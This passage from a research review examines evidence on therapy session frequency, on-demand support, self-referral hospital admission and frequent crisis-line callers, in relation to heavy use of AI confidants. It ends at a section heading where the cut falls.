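None of the five showed a difference in symptoms by the reviewers' standard. The reviewers required a p-value below 0.014, instead of the usual 0.05, because they were testing six outcomes and wanted to avoid false alarms. The comparison of 20 weeks with three years had a p-value of 0.037, which most researchers would have counted as a difference.

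The evidence does not show that short therapy is as good as long therapy. Juul and colleagues combined four trials of CBT for anxiety, with 209 people in all, and found a difference of 0.08 standard deviations between shorter and longer therapy. The plausible range ran from −0.47 to 0.63, which includes a medium-sized advantage for either. They rated every trial as having a high risk of bias and the certainty of the evidence as very low throughout. Only one trial reported serious adverse events, so there is almost no randomised evidence on whether longer therapy does more harm.

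The review even found no evidence of a difference in the Dutch trial. The review compared weekly and twice-weekly patients separately for CBT and for interpersonal psychotherapy, which roughly halved the number of people in each comparison. A real but modest effect can easily go undetected with fewer people, and the same may have happened in several of the smaller trials.

For people with borderline personality disorder, six months of therapy did about as well as a year on symptoms, quality of life and daily functioning. This result is more informative because people with this diagnosis have long-standing difficulties with emotions and relationships, and might be expected to need the full year. It is some evidence against the idea that more support must help when problems are long-standing, but it doesn't show that someone who has been talking to an AI for six months should stop.

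### Several sessions a week, or a day

The most concentrated therapy in these trials was for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). A standard treatment is prolonged exposure, in which patients go over the traumatic memory in detail and practise approaching situations they have been avoiding. In *Massed v. standard prolonged exposure therapy for PTSD in military personnel*, Dell, Sbisa and colleagues (2023) assigned 138 Australian military personnel and veterans to ten 90-minute sessions over either two weeks or ten weeks.

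The trial tested whether the two-week version was no worse than the weekly one. The researchers decided in advance to accept a difference of up to 7 points on an interview scale from 0 to 80. Twelve months after the start of treatment, the 95% confidence interval ran from 6.8 points in favour of the two-week version to 3.9 points against it, so even the unfavourable end was within the margin. About 53% of the two-week group and 54% of the weekly group no longer had PTSD. However, roughly 40% of the 12-month scores were missing, partly because the researchers did not invite people who had left therapy for follow-up assessments.

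Trials of PTSD therapy show much the same pattern as the Dutch depression trial, with quicker relief from closely spaced sessions and no clear difference later on. Juul and colleagues include an American trial in which patients had ten sessions of prolonged exposure over either two weeks or eight. The two groups had almost identical symptom scores, 18.9 and 18.3 respectively. In a British trial of 61 people, a seven-day intensive version of cognitive therapy reduced symptoms faster than three months of weekly sessions and led to similar results overall.

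Intensive therapy also seems to keep more people in treatment. *Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a review, cites dropout of 21% when prolonged exposure sessions were at least twice a week and 34% when they were less frequent. A shorter course gives people less time to drop out, as in the Dutch trial. People who can set aside two weeks for therapy may also be unusually committed, although random assignment controls for this in trials that used it. In one programme, about 51% of patients' reactions were positive and 18% were negative, and patients mentioned short-term discomfort and the demands on their time.

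### Tapering and booster sessions

Therapists often taper therapy, widening the gaps between sessions as a person improves, so that people can take over the work themselves while help is still available. Fialho, Abouzahr and colleagues (2025), in *'Flexibility is the name of the game'*, asked 15 clinicians who treat psychosis and paranoia how they set the dose. In community services, the clinicians found it helpful to begin weekly and then move to every two weeks, with a review after 20 to 26 sessions. They thought their recommendations for community care also applied to digital therapies. These experienced clinicians were describing their own practice, which they had not compared with anything else.

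The best randomised evidence concerns booster sessions, which are extra contacts after the main course ends. In one trial in Juul and colleagues' review, 496 people with depression or anxiety had 8 or 12 weeks of internet CBT, with or without three boosters. Boosters improved symptoms and daily functioning after both course lengths, but not quality of life. Of the review's 19 trials, only this one both showed a benefit from extra contact and had enough participants by the reviewers' calculation.

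The people with boosters had more contact, and it was more widely spaced, so we can't tell from this trial which of these helped. To test tapering on its own, researchers would have to give everyone the same number of sessions and randomly assign them to equal or widening gaps. Juul and colleagues sort their trials by whether they varied the number of sessions, the weeks they covered or the length of each session, and have no category for this comparison. The Dutch trial doesn't test tapering either, because both groups moved to fortnightly sessions at the end.

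Some intensive programmes taper off sessions because a short course leaves little time to adjust. *Study protocol for a single-blind, parallel-group, randomized, controlled superiority trial* describes five consecutive days of prolonged exposure followed by boosters one, two and four weeks later. The trial compares this programme with ordinary weekly therapy, so any advantage could be attributed only to the programme as a whole. For now, the case for tapering an AI confidant's support would rest mainly on clinical habit and one trial of boosters.

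### Why closer sessions might work

Before their trial began, the Dutch researchers proposed two reasons why more frequent sessions might work better. Patients who come back sooner may remember more of the last session and learn the skills of the therapy better, and so recover faster. Frequent meetings may also strengthen the working relationship with the therapist, so that patients become more motivated and put in more effort. Bruijniks, Meeter and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic pathways of change in twice weekly versus once weekly sessions*, tested both ideas by measuring these factors repeatedly and checking whether changes in any of them came before changes in depression.

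Better recall did not lead to less depression, and neither did a stronger working relationship or more effort between sessions. The only explanation the data supported was improvement in interpersonal skills, such as seeing how events with other people affect one's mood. Early gains in these skills accounted for 1.26 points of the later fall in depression, but the plausible range for that figure came very close to zero. This is weak evidence, because the study tested many explanations in 200 people.

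Patients' motivation for therapy also tended to fall after their depression eased, as one would expect if people lose interest in treatment once they feel well enough. This fits the good-enough level model better than either explanation.

The therapists had rated recall themselves with a single question, so it may deserve another test. *Use and Effects of Therapist Memory Support Strategies in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Bruijniks, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of online CBT in which patients accurately recalled and applied only 50–60% of the points from the previous session. It also describes a trial in which some therapists used about 17 memory aids per session, such as asking patients to apply an idea to their own lives, while others used about 8. The extra aids improved recall of the last session (d = 0.35) but not of the therapy as a whole, and they did not lead to a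 larger drop in depression from its starting level. In videos of 75 patients from the Dutch trial, aids that got patients to work out ideas for themselves were associated with lower depression at the next session, but not with better recall or more improvement by the end.

Wider gaps between sessions give patients more time to practise. A patient who learns on Monday to question a gloomy prediction needs to have some gloomy predictions before the next session. In exposure therapy, according to Dell and colleagues, patients learn a new, safer association that comes to dominate the old fear without erasing it, and some researchers expect this learning to last longer when sessions are spread out or the gaps grow. Dell and colleagues' own results gave no sign that closely spaced sessions had this drawback. But both groups did exercises between sessions, and therapists phoned everyone one, three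 and six weeks after therapy to encourage more, so the two-week patients may have done much of their practising after treatment.

For PTSD there is also good reason to keep gaps short, because patients use them to avoid what they fear. *Effectiveness of massed cognitive processing therapy for posttraumatic stress disorder* lists less avoidance between sessions among the reasons for holding them daily or up to three times a week. Whether a gap helps therefore depends on what a person does in it, and Ruth and Tom could spend theirs trying things out or staying in bed.

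### Doses that nobody has tested

Every intensive treatment described here had an end date. Prolonged exposure took place daily for two weeks, and cognitive processing therapy, another treatment for PTSD, for one to four weeks. The most frequent contact was two video sessions a day for five days, in a small study. The longest treatment in Juul and colleagues' review lasted three years, but on a schedule. None of these trials tested daily contact without an end date or many short contacts a day, which are both ordinary ways of using an AI confidant.

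The published results can't be extrapolated to such doses. The night-time worrier from the first section contacts the AI 42 times a week. If each contact beyond the first added 0.596 standard deviations, as the second weekly session appeared to do before adjustment, the worrier would be an implausible 24 standard deviations better off than with weekly help. The effect of frequency must level off or reverse at some point, but no trial has tested high enough frequencies to find where.

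The content of the contact also matters. In prolonged exposure, a patient comes back every day to face a fear and the therapist tries to stop them from escaping it, whereas the worrier comes back six times a night to make a fear go away. Trials of intensive therapy show that people can tolerate and benefit from daily exposure sessions for a few weeks, but that is no reason to expect the same from daily reassurance.

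## Studies of help that patients can call on when they want it

In all the trials described so far, therapists or researchers set the schedule. An AI confidant has no schedule, so the closest human evidence comes from services that let patients decide when to make contact. These include some internet therapy programmes, phone coaching for people who self-harm, and psychiatric wards where patients can admit themselves.

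### Support on request in internet therapy

In internet-delivered CBT, patients work through written lessons and exercises online while a therapist supports them by message. Weekly messages take up therapists' time, so several teams have tested whether patients do as well when they get support only on request.

Käll, Olsson Lynch and colleagues (2023), in *Scheduled Support Versus Support on Demand in Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, randomly assigned 99 Swedes with social anxiety disorder, a strong fear of being judged by others, to scheduled or on-demand support. Everyone had the same nine weekly lessons. In the scheduled group, each person had their own therapist, who sent feedback on a fixed day. People in the on-demand group could write to the staff whenever they liked, and whichever therapist was on duty would answer. They sent an average of 0.44 messages each over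 the whole treatment, and none of them sent more than four. People in the scheduled group sent an average of 15.

The two groups improved by about the same amount. On a social anxiety scale from 0 to 144, the average fell from 58.8 to 37.8 with scheduled support and from 69.7 to 47.6 with support on request. The difference in improvement was 0.02 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.37 to 0.43. But the on-request group happened to start 11 points higher, and people with higher starting scores tended to improve faster in this trial, so the comparison may make support on request look slightly better than it was.

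Patients used the option more, though still not much, in *Randomized controlled trial of internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* (Hadjistavropoulos, Schneider and colleagues, 2017). Among 180 people with depression or anxiety, those with optional support sent an average of 1.70 messages, compared with 3.96 for those with standard weekly support. Symptoms fell substantially in both groups and were still lower three months later. But only 57% of the optional group completed the course, compared with 82% of the standard group. Similarly, Käll and colleagues found that people completed 64% of the lessons when support was on request and 79% when it was scheduled. Regular messages from a therapist seem to help people keep going with the lessons, though it is unclear how much the last few matter.

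The largest trial was less favourable to support on request. Kleiboer, Donker and colleagues (2015), in *A randomized controlled trial on the role of support*, assigned 537 adults with mild to moderate symptoms to one of five groups. Three groups had the same online problem-solving therapy, one with no support, one with support on request and one with weekly support. The fourth had only general chat or email contact, and the fifth was a waiting list. After six weeks, only the group with weekly support had improved significantly more on depression than the waiting list. This doesn't quite prove that weekly support is better than support on request, because two treatments with similar effects can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

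Kleiboer and colleagues' trial also included people who had the same lessons but could not ask for support, so it comes close to testing the effect of availability itself. The option to ask brought no clear benefit. *Internet-based treatment of social phobia* (2011) made the same comparison with 81 people over ten weeks. All its groups improved a lot, including the one with no support, and there were no substantial differences between them. But with about 27 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation.

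Faster replies did not help either. In a 2020 trial with 675 patients (*Transdiagnostic Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy with therapist support offered once-weekly*), Hadjistavropoulos, Peynenburg and colleagues gave some patients a reply to every email within one business day, in addition to the usual weekly support. Therapists spent 155 minutes on each of these patients, compared with 109 for weekly support alone, but the patients did not improve more, engage more or rate the treatment more highly. One business day is still much longer than an AI takes to reply, so the trial doesn't show whether an instant answer at one in the morning would help more.

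Most of the 401 patients in *Preference trial of internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* (Hadjistavropoulos, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) chose scheduled support, while 22% chose optional support. Those who chose optional support started with less anxiety and panic. They improved about as much as the others, but because patients chose their own group, differences between the groups may have affected this result.

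These trials are some evidence against the fear that people will lean on help just because it is there. It is less clear why patients asked for so little. The lessons may have answered most of their questions, and people with social anxiety may be especially reluctant to bother a therapist they have never met. Others may have been giving up, and a therapist who waits for messages can't tell these patients from those who are doing well. *Examining the Utility of a Sleep Resource* describes a clinic where therapists therefore check weekly symptom questionnaires as part of routine care, even when support is optional, and contact patients whose anxiety scores rise by five points or more.

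The trials provide almost no evidence about heavy use because it was very rare. Therapists' time can also limit support on request. *Internet-based cognitive behavioral intervention for adolescents with anxiety disorders*, the plan for a newer trial, allows therapists at most 15 minutes a week per patient for feedback, whether planned or on demand.

### Phone coaching between sessions

Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a treatment for borderline personality disorder, combines individual sessions with group training in skills such as tolerating distress. Patients can also phone their therapist between sessions. According to *Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder*, many of these patients find it hard to ask for help and may rely on self-harm to get it. Therapists encourage them to call before they hurt themselves. On the call, the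 therapist assesses the risk and reminds the patient of skills that might get them through the next few hours. Patients may also call to repair their relationship with the therapist.

DBT pauses this contact for 24 hours after a patient self-harms, except where the therapist has to deal with a threat to life. The usual reason is that extra warmth and attention straight after self-harm could reward it. Patients who call before they self-harm get that attention for asking for help instead.

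There is little evidence on how much the calls add. *Reviewing the availability, efficacy and clinical utility of Telepsychology* looked for randomised trials and before-and-after studies of phone coaching in DBT and found none, so both the coaching and the 24-hour rule rest mainly on theory and clinical experience. The review did find studies that counted calls, including one in which therapists received an average of 2.55 a month. In another, patients who had more contact between sessions were more satisfied, as were their therapists, and these patients also stayed in treatment longer and had a larger decrease in psychosocial problems. Calls that overstepped a therapist's personal limits were not linked to any of these outcomes.

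These results are reassuring about frequent contact, at least within the range that therapists allow. But patients who get on well with their therapist may both call more and stay in therapy longer, so the calls themselves may have had no effect.

People with eating disorders who used coaching to resist urges made up to four calls a day, averaging six minutes each. This is similar in frequency and length to the night-time worrier's six five-minute exchanges, but coaching is meant to leave people with something to try, while the worrier is left with only an answer.

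### Hospital admission without a gatekeeper

Some Nordic and Dutch hospitals let certain patients admit themselves for a few nights, though staff might reasonably fear that patients would fill the beds. Westling, Daukantaitė and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Brief Admission to Hospital by Self-referral for Individuals Who Self-harm*, tested self-admission in southern Sweden with 125 adults who self-harmed and were at risk of suicide. All had recently spent at least a week in hospital or made at least three emergency visits within six months. The researchers randomly gave half of them access to self-referral on top of their usual care.

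Each of these patients negotiated a contract with the ward and their outpatient clinician that let them decide when to come in, for up to three nights at a time and up to three times a month. They brought their own medication, took responsibility for their own safety and could have one or two conversations a day with ward staff, but they did not see the ward's doctor. A patient who self-harmed during the stay had to leave, after a talk about what had gone wrong, but could use the contract again later. Self-harm usually prolongs an ordinary admission, so the contract removed a possible reward for it, much as the 24-hour rule in DBT is meant to do.

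| Average days in hospital | Six months before | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with self-referral | 60.0 | 45.5 | 30.1 |
| of which self-referred | none | 9.6 | 6.1 |
| Patients without it | 51.6 | 40.6 | 29.4 |

The contract allowed 54 nights in six months, and patients used less than a fifth of them. Access did not noticeably change total time in hospital, which fell by about half in both groups. Self-referred stays made up about a fifth of that time for the patients who had them. The groups did not differ significantly in compulsory admissions, emergency visits or self-harm.

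Patients with access improved more than the control group at getting around outside the home, but not in the other five areas of daily functioning. Six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would give at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time, so the difference could be due to chance. Westling and colleagues think the improvement was real, because the group with access also improved over time in three other areas and the control group did not improve significantly in any.

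A control group is essential for interpreting these results. *When patients decide the admission* (Nyttingnes and Ruud, 2020) followed 57 Norwegian patients for two years before and two years after they signed a similar contract. Admissions rose from 203 to 498, but most were short, and total days in hospital fell by 44%, from 7,172 to 3,994. The contract may not have caused this fall. The paper also describes a small randomised trial elsewhere in Norway in which days in hospital fell by almost 45% both with and without access. Hospitals tend to offer these contracts after a bad period, and many patients would have spent less time in hospital afterwards anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. This effect could also explain the fall in inpatient care among 38 Swedish patients in *Patient-initiated brief admission* (Hagsäter, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2025), which had no control group.

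The Norwegian patients also used much less help than they could have. Their contract allowed stays of up to five days with 14 days between them, and *Patient-controlled admission contracts* calculates that this permitted at most 38 stays in two years. The 57 patients averaged seven, and ten of them never asked for one. Full wards explain only a little of the low use, since staff turned down 50 of 476 requests for lack of a bed.

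A Danish study had a less favourable result. It compared 422 patients who had signed contracts for access with 2,110 similar patients who had not. Westling and colleagues report that the patients without access used fewer inpatient services and less medication, but Nyttingnes and Ruud describe the study as finding no important differences. The researchers could match patients only on their records, so those with access may have been more ill in ways the records missed.

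In one trial, some adolescents who had attempted suicide received a card that guaranteed readmission on demand. Within a year, 6% of those with the card had made another attempt, compared with 12% of those without it, according to the review *Effects of interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents*. The difference was not statistically significant, and the review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

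### Four years of access

Daukantaitė, Lindkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Admission by Self‐Referral*, followed 62 people from the Swedish trial for four years after they gained access to self-referral. Average use fell from about 8 days in the first six months to about 4 in the last six. Of the 62 people, 40 used self-referral very little throughout, 14 used it often at first and then less, and eight used it heavily for all four years.

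A few participants said that secure access had taught them to manage without it. One wrote that they had learned to seek help in time and no longer needed the admissions. But use in the original group fell from 9.2 to 3.0 days per half-year, while use in the control group, who gained access a year later, fell only from 5.8 to 4.4. This is what we would expect if much of the early use reflected a crisis that had brought people into the trial and then passed. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, though, and with so few people it may be noise. The follow-up also lost half of the 125 participants, including six who died by suicide or from complications of self-harm, so the long-term results probably look better than they would have with everyone included.

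The study's eight heavy users are the most relevant to worries about dependence. Crisis lines also have a small group of people who call very often. Six of the eight said self-referral had helped them a lot to handle their problems, and none who answered was dissatisfied. They also had more difficulty looking after themselves than the light users, and three of the seven who answered had self-harmed in the past week, compared with one of 36 light users. Perhaps they used self-referral more because they had more to cope with. Their use counts as reliance if the stays helped and as dependence if they didn't. Their satisfaction doesn't prove that the stays helped, and nobody tested this by randomly assigning some of them to lose access.

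Access also had a drawback that the trial's main outcomes would not show. One participant reported that emergency staff refused to help because self-referral was available, and that ordinary care was available only after the month's three stays were used up. Another gave up the contract because it led to too many arguments. In these cases the other services, not the patients, had withdrawn. Doctors or family could also withdraw from someone if they know that person can always talk to an AI.

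### Repeated reassurance against dependable support

Two well-known psychological mechanisms lead to opposite predictions about unlimited access. One is the cycle of brief relief and repeated asking described in the first section, which occurs in OCD and health anxiety, a persistent fear of being seriously ill. According to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, an answer makes the feared event seem less likely and passes some of the responsibility to the person who gave it. But the person who asked doesn't find out that nothing terrible would have happened if they hadn't, so the fear continues.

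The relief also makes them more likely to ask next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, because removing something unpleasant rewards the behaviour. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* adds that many people come to doubt whether the reassurance was accurate or sincere and ask again, which strains the relationship and makes the replies worse. The strain is painful, but it limits the asking somewhat, because a friend who keeps hearing the same question eventually shows impatience.

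The evidence for this well-known cycle is limited. People with OCD who seek reassurance have more severe obsessions on average, but the severe obsessions could be causing them to seek it. The explanation of how reassurance keeps the fear going depends partly on the broader theory that compulsions and safety behaviours prevent people from learning that they are safe.

The other mechanism is what the psychologist Brooke Feeney called the "dependency paradox" in studies of couples. A partner who reliably gives support when it's needed can make the other person more independent. Someone who is sure of help doesn't have to keep checking that it is there, and can take on things that might go wrong. This is the secure base of attachment theory from the first section.

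Studies of self-referred admission offer some support for applying this idea outside couples. Several participants in Daukantaitė and colleagues' study found simply having access reassuring, and one said it had helped them tolerate distressing times. Nyttingnes and Ruud report that in the first Norwegian scheme, even patients who had never used their contract felt safer for having it. However, these are self-reports, and Westling and colleagues' trial did not find that feeling safer led to less time in hospital.

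The two mechanisms can look identical on the first night. Suppose the night-time worrier asks six questions that night. If reassurance is keeping the worry going, the number might stay at six a night, for a total of 144 over 24 nights, or it might rise. If dependable support is making the worrier more confident, the number might fall by a quarter each night, for a total of about 24 over the same period, with fewer than one every two nights by the tenth night. Researchers could not tell the two mechanisms apart in a single evening, and might never do so if they recorded only the worrier's mood after each answer.

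Which mechanism applies probably depends on what the person wants from the contact. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* distinguishes seeking reassurance from seeking support. People with either condition sought reassurance in response to a perceived threat and found the urge hard to resist. Significantly fewer people with health anxiety than with OCD said they sought support. The distinction matters because people can get support ("this is frightening, help me get through it") even if the uncertainty remains, whereas reassurance ("is my heart all right?") requires a certainty that nobody can provide for long.

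We should therefore expect the reassurance cycle when someone keeps asking about a danger that no answer can rule out, and when asking takes the place of finding out that they can cope. Dependable support is more likely to lead to independence when it helps the person do something they would otherwise avoid, such as using a skill or going to a difficult appointment. It also suggests independence if *having* access calms the person before they use it, as it did for some of the Swedish patients. The worrier already knows that the AI is there and still needs the answer.

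The same person could show both patterns. The worrier might plan a hard conversation with an employer at lunchtime, have it, and then seek that kind of help less often, but still ask about the same flutter every night. Total use would then be a poor measure of whether access was helping.

None of the services in this section offered unlimited access. Therapists had other patients, and the hospitals capped how long and how often patients could stay. These limits may have prevented harmful use, or they may have made no difference to people who rarely came near them. Some patients wanted longer stays, and in the first Norwegian scheme patients and their families also criticised the compulsory gap between stays. To measure the caps' effect, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to contracts with and without them.

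## Crisis-line evidence: people who call very often

Crisis lines come closer to unlimited access than any of the services described so far. They cost the caller little or nothing, many answer at any hour, and a caller can usually ring again straight after hanging up. They are meant for one-off emergencies, but some people ring day after day. Studies define frequent callers by a minimum number of calls a month, ranging from 8 to 20 or more. These callers are probably the best human comparison for heavy users of an AI confidant, although they sometimes have to wait on hold and usually reach a different stranger each time.

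### How 3% of callers made 60% of calls

The most cited figures come from Lifeline, Australia's largest crisis line. *Frequent callers to crisis helplines* (Spittal, Fedyszyn and colleagues, 2015) started with all 850,344 calls Lifeline received between December 2011 and May 2013. To keep callers anonymous, Lifeline replaced each phone number with a random code, and the researchers treated each code as one person.

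Lifeline's rule of thumb for a frequent caller was 20 calls in a month, or 0.667 calls a day. The researchers applied this rate to every period from one week to the full 549 days and counted anyone who reached it in any period as a frequent caller. A person could therefore qualify with 20 calls in 30 days or five calls in one week. If each question counted as a call, the night-time worrier, who asks six questions a night, would meet the one-week threshold on the first night.

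| | People | Calls | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent callers | 2,594 (2.6%) | 247,547 (60.1%) | 95.4 |
| Everyone else | 95,580 (97.4%) | 164,178 (39.9%) | 1.7 |
| All callers | 98,174 | 411,725 | 4.2 |

The average of 4.2 calls per caller is misleading, because more than three-quarters of callers rang only once, while the busiest rang 3,259 times, nearly six times a day for a year and a half. If the frequent callers had made half as many calls, the average would have fallen to 2.9, even if the other 97% had called just as often. Average use of an AI confidant could mislead in the same way, because a product could double it by changing the habits of a very small group.

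The skew can also mislead helpline staff about their callers. A volunteer who takes ten calls in a shift will speak to frequent callers in about six of them, even though hardly any callers are frequent. That volunteer could easily conclude that most people who ring a crisis line become dependent on it.

The 60% figure is uncertain because the researchers had to leave out the 40.6% of calls that came from blocked numbers. If frequent callers made none of those calls, their true share would be about 33%, and if they made all of them it would be about 78%. Identifying callers by phone number also counts someone who uses several phones as several people, and people who share a phone as one. Mishara and Côté (2024), in *How to Help Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines*, found a similar problem on the American line now called 988, where services such as Skype can route many people's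 calls through a single number.

The share of calls made by frequent callers also depends on the threshold chosen. On the American line, 185 callers rang 30 or more times in October 2020. They were 0.2% of callers and made 7% of the calls, about 61 each. That share is much smaller than the Australian study's 60%, but the American figure covers one month and uses a higher threshold. The Australian study covers 18 months and includes every call from anyone who called often enough in a single week to meet its definition. Spittal and colleagues acknowledge that this definition groups people who called often for a short time with people who did so for much longer.

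### Who frequent callers are

Frequent callers to helplines are often lonely, but most also have many other problems. Helpline staff have often assumed that these callers are just lonely and have no real crisis. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016), which summarises a University of Melbourne research programme, reports a survey of 317 people who had just spoken to Lifeline. Sixty-nine of them said they had called at least 20 times in the past month. When asked what had prompted their latest call, 86% of these 69 said they regularly called to let Lifeline know how they were feeling, 59% said they had nobody else to talk to, and 39% said they were in an immediate crisis.

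*Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers* (Mishara, Côté and Dargis, 2022) reports that in the same survey, 55% of frequent callers said sickness or disability kept them from working, compared with 19% of people who had called once. Lifeline Australia's *Frequent Help Seeker Project Alpha Closure Report & Recommendations* (2025) reports that 74% of frequent callers live alone, compared with 47% of other callers.

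Frequent callers also seem to be at higher risk of suicide, but the best-known evidence for this has a flaw. In Spittal and colleagues' records, staff had identified suicide as a safety issue for 75% of frequent callers and 21% of the others. However, a person counted as at risk if staff had recorded the issue in *any* of their calls, so people who called more had more chances to be counted. If every call had a 12.5% chance of leading to such a record, someone who made 1.7 calls would have about a 21% chance of being counted, and someone who made ten calls would have a 74% chance. Frequent callers averaged 95 calls, so these figures could arise even if they were at no greater risk on any given call. The records of age show the same effect, since staff had no age for 44% of the other callers but for only 0.2% of the frequent ones.

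A study of 789 patients with symptoms of depression at Australian general practices provides better evidence. All of them answered the same questions about suicidal thoughts, and those who used helplines at least weekly were more likely to report such thoughts, although only 16 people used helplines that often. Mishara and colleagues conclude that frequent callers are at least as suicidal as other callers. That seems about right, and it means that nobody can safely treat a call as routine just because the person has already called many times that month.

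In the general practice study, frequent callers were more likely than other patients to see a psychologist, a psychiatrist or several family doctors, and to go to an emergency department. This is also evidence against the idea that people ring helplines because they have no other care. Frequent callers were, however, less satisfied with their access to health services. So when an AI responds to heavy use by suggesting professional help, the person may often already have that help and find it insufficient.

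### Three patterns of calling

In *Frequent Users of Crisis Helplines*, Middleton (2017) interviewed 19 of the survey's 69 frequent callers to find out why people keep calling. All 19 described at least one of three patterns.

Nine people were reactive callers, who rang when something set off anxiety or depression. One said they might ring five times a day in a bad environment and very little when away from what upset them. Nine were support-seeking callers, who rang when they needed emotional support, for instance to talk about their day because they had nobody at home to tell. Five people described both patterns.

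The other six were dependent callers, whose calls had become part of their daily routine whatever was happening in their lives. They tended to tell the same story each time, often about something in the past. One compared the habit to an addiction, and another rang every night out of boredom and loneliness. This group included five of the seven men Middleton interviewed but only one of the twelve women, though with so few people the difference may be due to chance.

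"Dependent" here describes a routine, which isn't necessarily dependence as defined in the first section. If someone rings every night at nine, feels less alone and sleeps better for it, that is reliance. The interviews can't reliably distinguish the two, because Middleton had no measure of how the callers would have been without the calls.

The patterns suggest that one rule would not suit everybody. A fixed call each evening might work well for someone who rings at nine out of habit, but it would help a reactive caller whose trouble starts at three in the afternoon much less. The night-time worrier is more like the reactive caller. A support-seeking caller may mainly need more company, which neither a limit nor a schedule provides.

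People can also move from one pattern to another. One young man first rang Lifeline when he had suicidal thoughts, then rang about once a month, and five years later was ringing three to five times a day. Another caller started ringing often after a counsellor suggested calling at the first warning signs instead of waiting to feel suicidal. Therapists give similar advice in dialectical behaviour therapy. More calls could mean that a caller was getting worse or had learned to ask for help in time.

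### Whether the service keeps people calling

Pirkis and colleagues conclude that the way helplines work, especially their anonymity and unlimited calls, reinforces frequent calling. Middleton, who carried out the interviews, is more cautious, writing that the service model "may in fact reinforce" the behaviour.

This account is plausible. More than half of the interviewees said it mattered that Lifeline was always available. Most calls were limited to about 30 minutes, but this didn't trouble people much because they could ring back. One man said that half an hour gave him a little space, after which he might wait two or three hours and phone again. Callers who got an unhelpful counsellor hung up and tried for a better one. Lifeline treated every call as a first call, so callers had to retell their story each time. Middleton thinks this may have helped keep some of them brooding on it.

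But the evidence is weak. It consists largely of what 19 people who were still calling very often said about why they call. People who had used the service and stopped would have been just as informative. The interviews also excluded anyone who was in immediate crisis or unwilling to give contact details. Nobody compared Lifeline with a similar line that limited calls or remembered its callers, so we can't tell from the interviews whether these people would have called just as often under different rules because of their illness and isolation.

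Mishara and Côté listened to calls on the American line to study whether frequent calling helps the callers. They compared the first and last calls of a month for 105 frequent callers. Callers' emotions changed little from the beginning of a call to the end, except that fewer seemed apprehensive. The last call of the month was much like the first. They then chose 24 frequent callers at random and assessed 318 of their calls. Over the month, they saw no noticeable change in 63% of these callers and marked improvement in three of them.

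The callers were somewhat more positive. In 36 survey responses from 17 frequent callers, 64% agreed at least somewhat that the call had left them feeling better or calmer, and 53% that it had given them more control over suicidal thoughts. This looks like the familiar gap between relief after a conversation and lasting improvement. But these people had been ill for years, and a month without change may be a fair result if they would otherwise have got worse, which we can't tell without a comparison group.

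In 47% of the first and last calls, the counsellor expressed no empathy. Counsellors focused on what the caller would do right after hanging up, and treated small daily problems as emergencies. Empathetic calls seemed to go better, but Mishara and Côté had too few of them to confirm this statistically. These results therefore show that frequent callers gained little from rather poor conversations, but better ones might have helped more.

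### What the research review found

Mishara and colleagues searched for every study of frequent callers to crisis lines published in English or French up to May 2020 and found 27. Nine of these gave no clear definition of a frequent caller, and nine counted anyone who had called more than once. One older study set the threshold at 19 calls in two years, which is less than one a month. Only nine studies covered people who called at least eight times a month, and most of what is known about how such people differ from other callers comes from a few Australian studies.

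The reviewers gathered ten recommendations from the 27 studies. Most are based on clinical experience, and there is very little evidence on whether any of them works.

| Recommendation | Argument for it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage frequent callers to stop or nearly stop | Frees lines for urgent crises | May abandon people who are at risk |
| Limit the number and length of calls | May help callers control the habit | May abandon people who are at risk |
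| Give each caller one assigned helper | More consistent support | May encourage dependence |
| Write a plan that all helpers follow | More consistent support | Takes a lot of staff time |
| Ring the caller at regular times | Eases pressure on the lines | Help may be missing when most needed |
| Involve family and friends | They are around more of the time | Some callers have nobody willing |
| Offer brief treatment for anxiety and depression | May reduce symptoms | Goes beyond crisis support |
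| Keep taking calls whenever staff are free | Needs no extra resources | Does nothing for frustrated helpers |
| Give helpers supervision and support | Helps them respond better | May not reduce calls |
| Use paid staff instead of volunteers | More regular and consistent | Costs more, with no evidence that callers benefit |

Several of these measures can have opposing effects. Assigning a caller one helper is meant to make support more consistent, but the caller may become attached to that person. Staff can also ring callers too often when calls are scheduled. At one American centre in the 1970s, a staff member remarked, "We are the chronic callers around here," and staff made 44% of the calls in a study there.

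### Limits, assigned helpers and scheduled calls

The earliest trial of a planned response to frequent callers was Barmann's in 1980, which Mishara and colleagues include in their review. It covered 14 people in the United States who had rung a suicide prevention centre five times a day for at least a month. The centre limited the length of their calls and gave each person a specific counsellor, who rang at set times. In a 1994 Canadian study, staff encouraged five people who each rang more than ten times a month to write letters to the helpline. A year later Hall and Schlosar described limits on repeat callers to a Canadian Samaritans line, but their study had no comparison group.

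Pirkis and colleagues call these results promising because callers rang less or spent less time on the phone. Hall and Schlosar also found some sign that callers became less suicidal. But the first two studies had only 19 callers between them, and a fall in calls is hard to interpret when the treatment is partly a limit on calls. If a helpline allows one call a day to someone who used to make five, the number of calls will fall by 80% whether the person is coping better, ringing a different helpline for the other four, or sitting at home feeling desperate. Researchers would have to measure symptoms, self-harm and contact with other services to distinguish these outcomes, and few have done so.

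The Wellbeing Support Program, a newer Australian scheme, gave callers 12 prearranged calls from trained helpers, so the contact had a known end, as in a course of therapy. Participants were satisfied, and written records and interviews with 20 of them suggested some improvement. But the program had no comparison group, and only 45% of participants stayed to the end, which probably makes the results look better than they were.

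### The Melbourne service model

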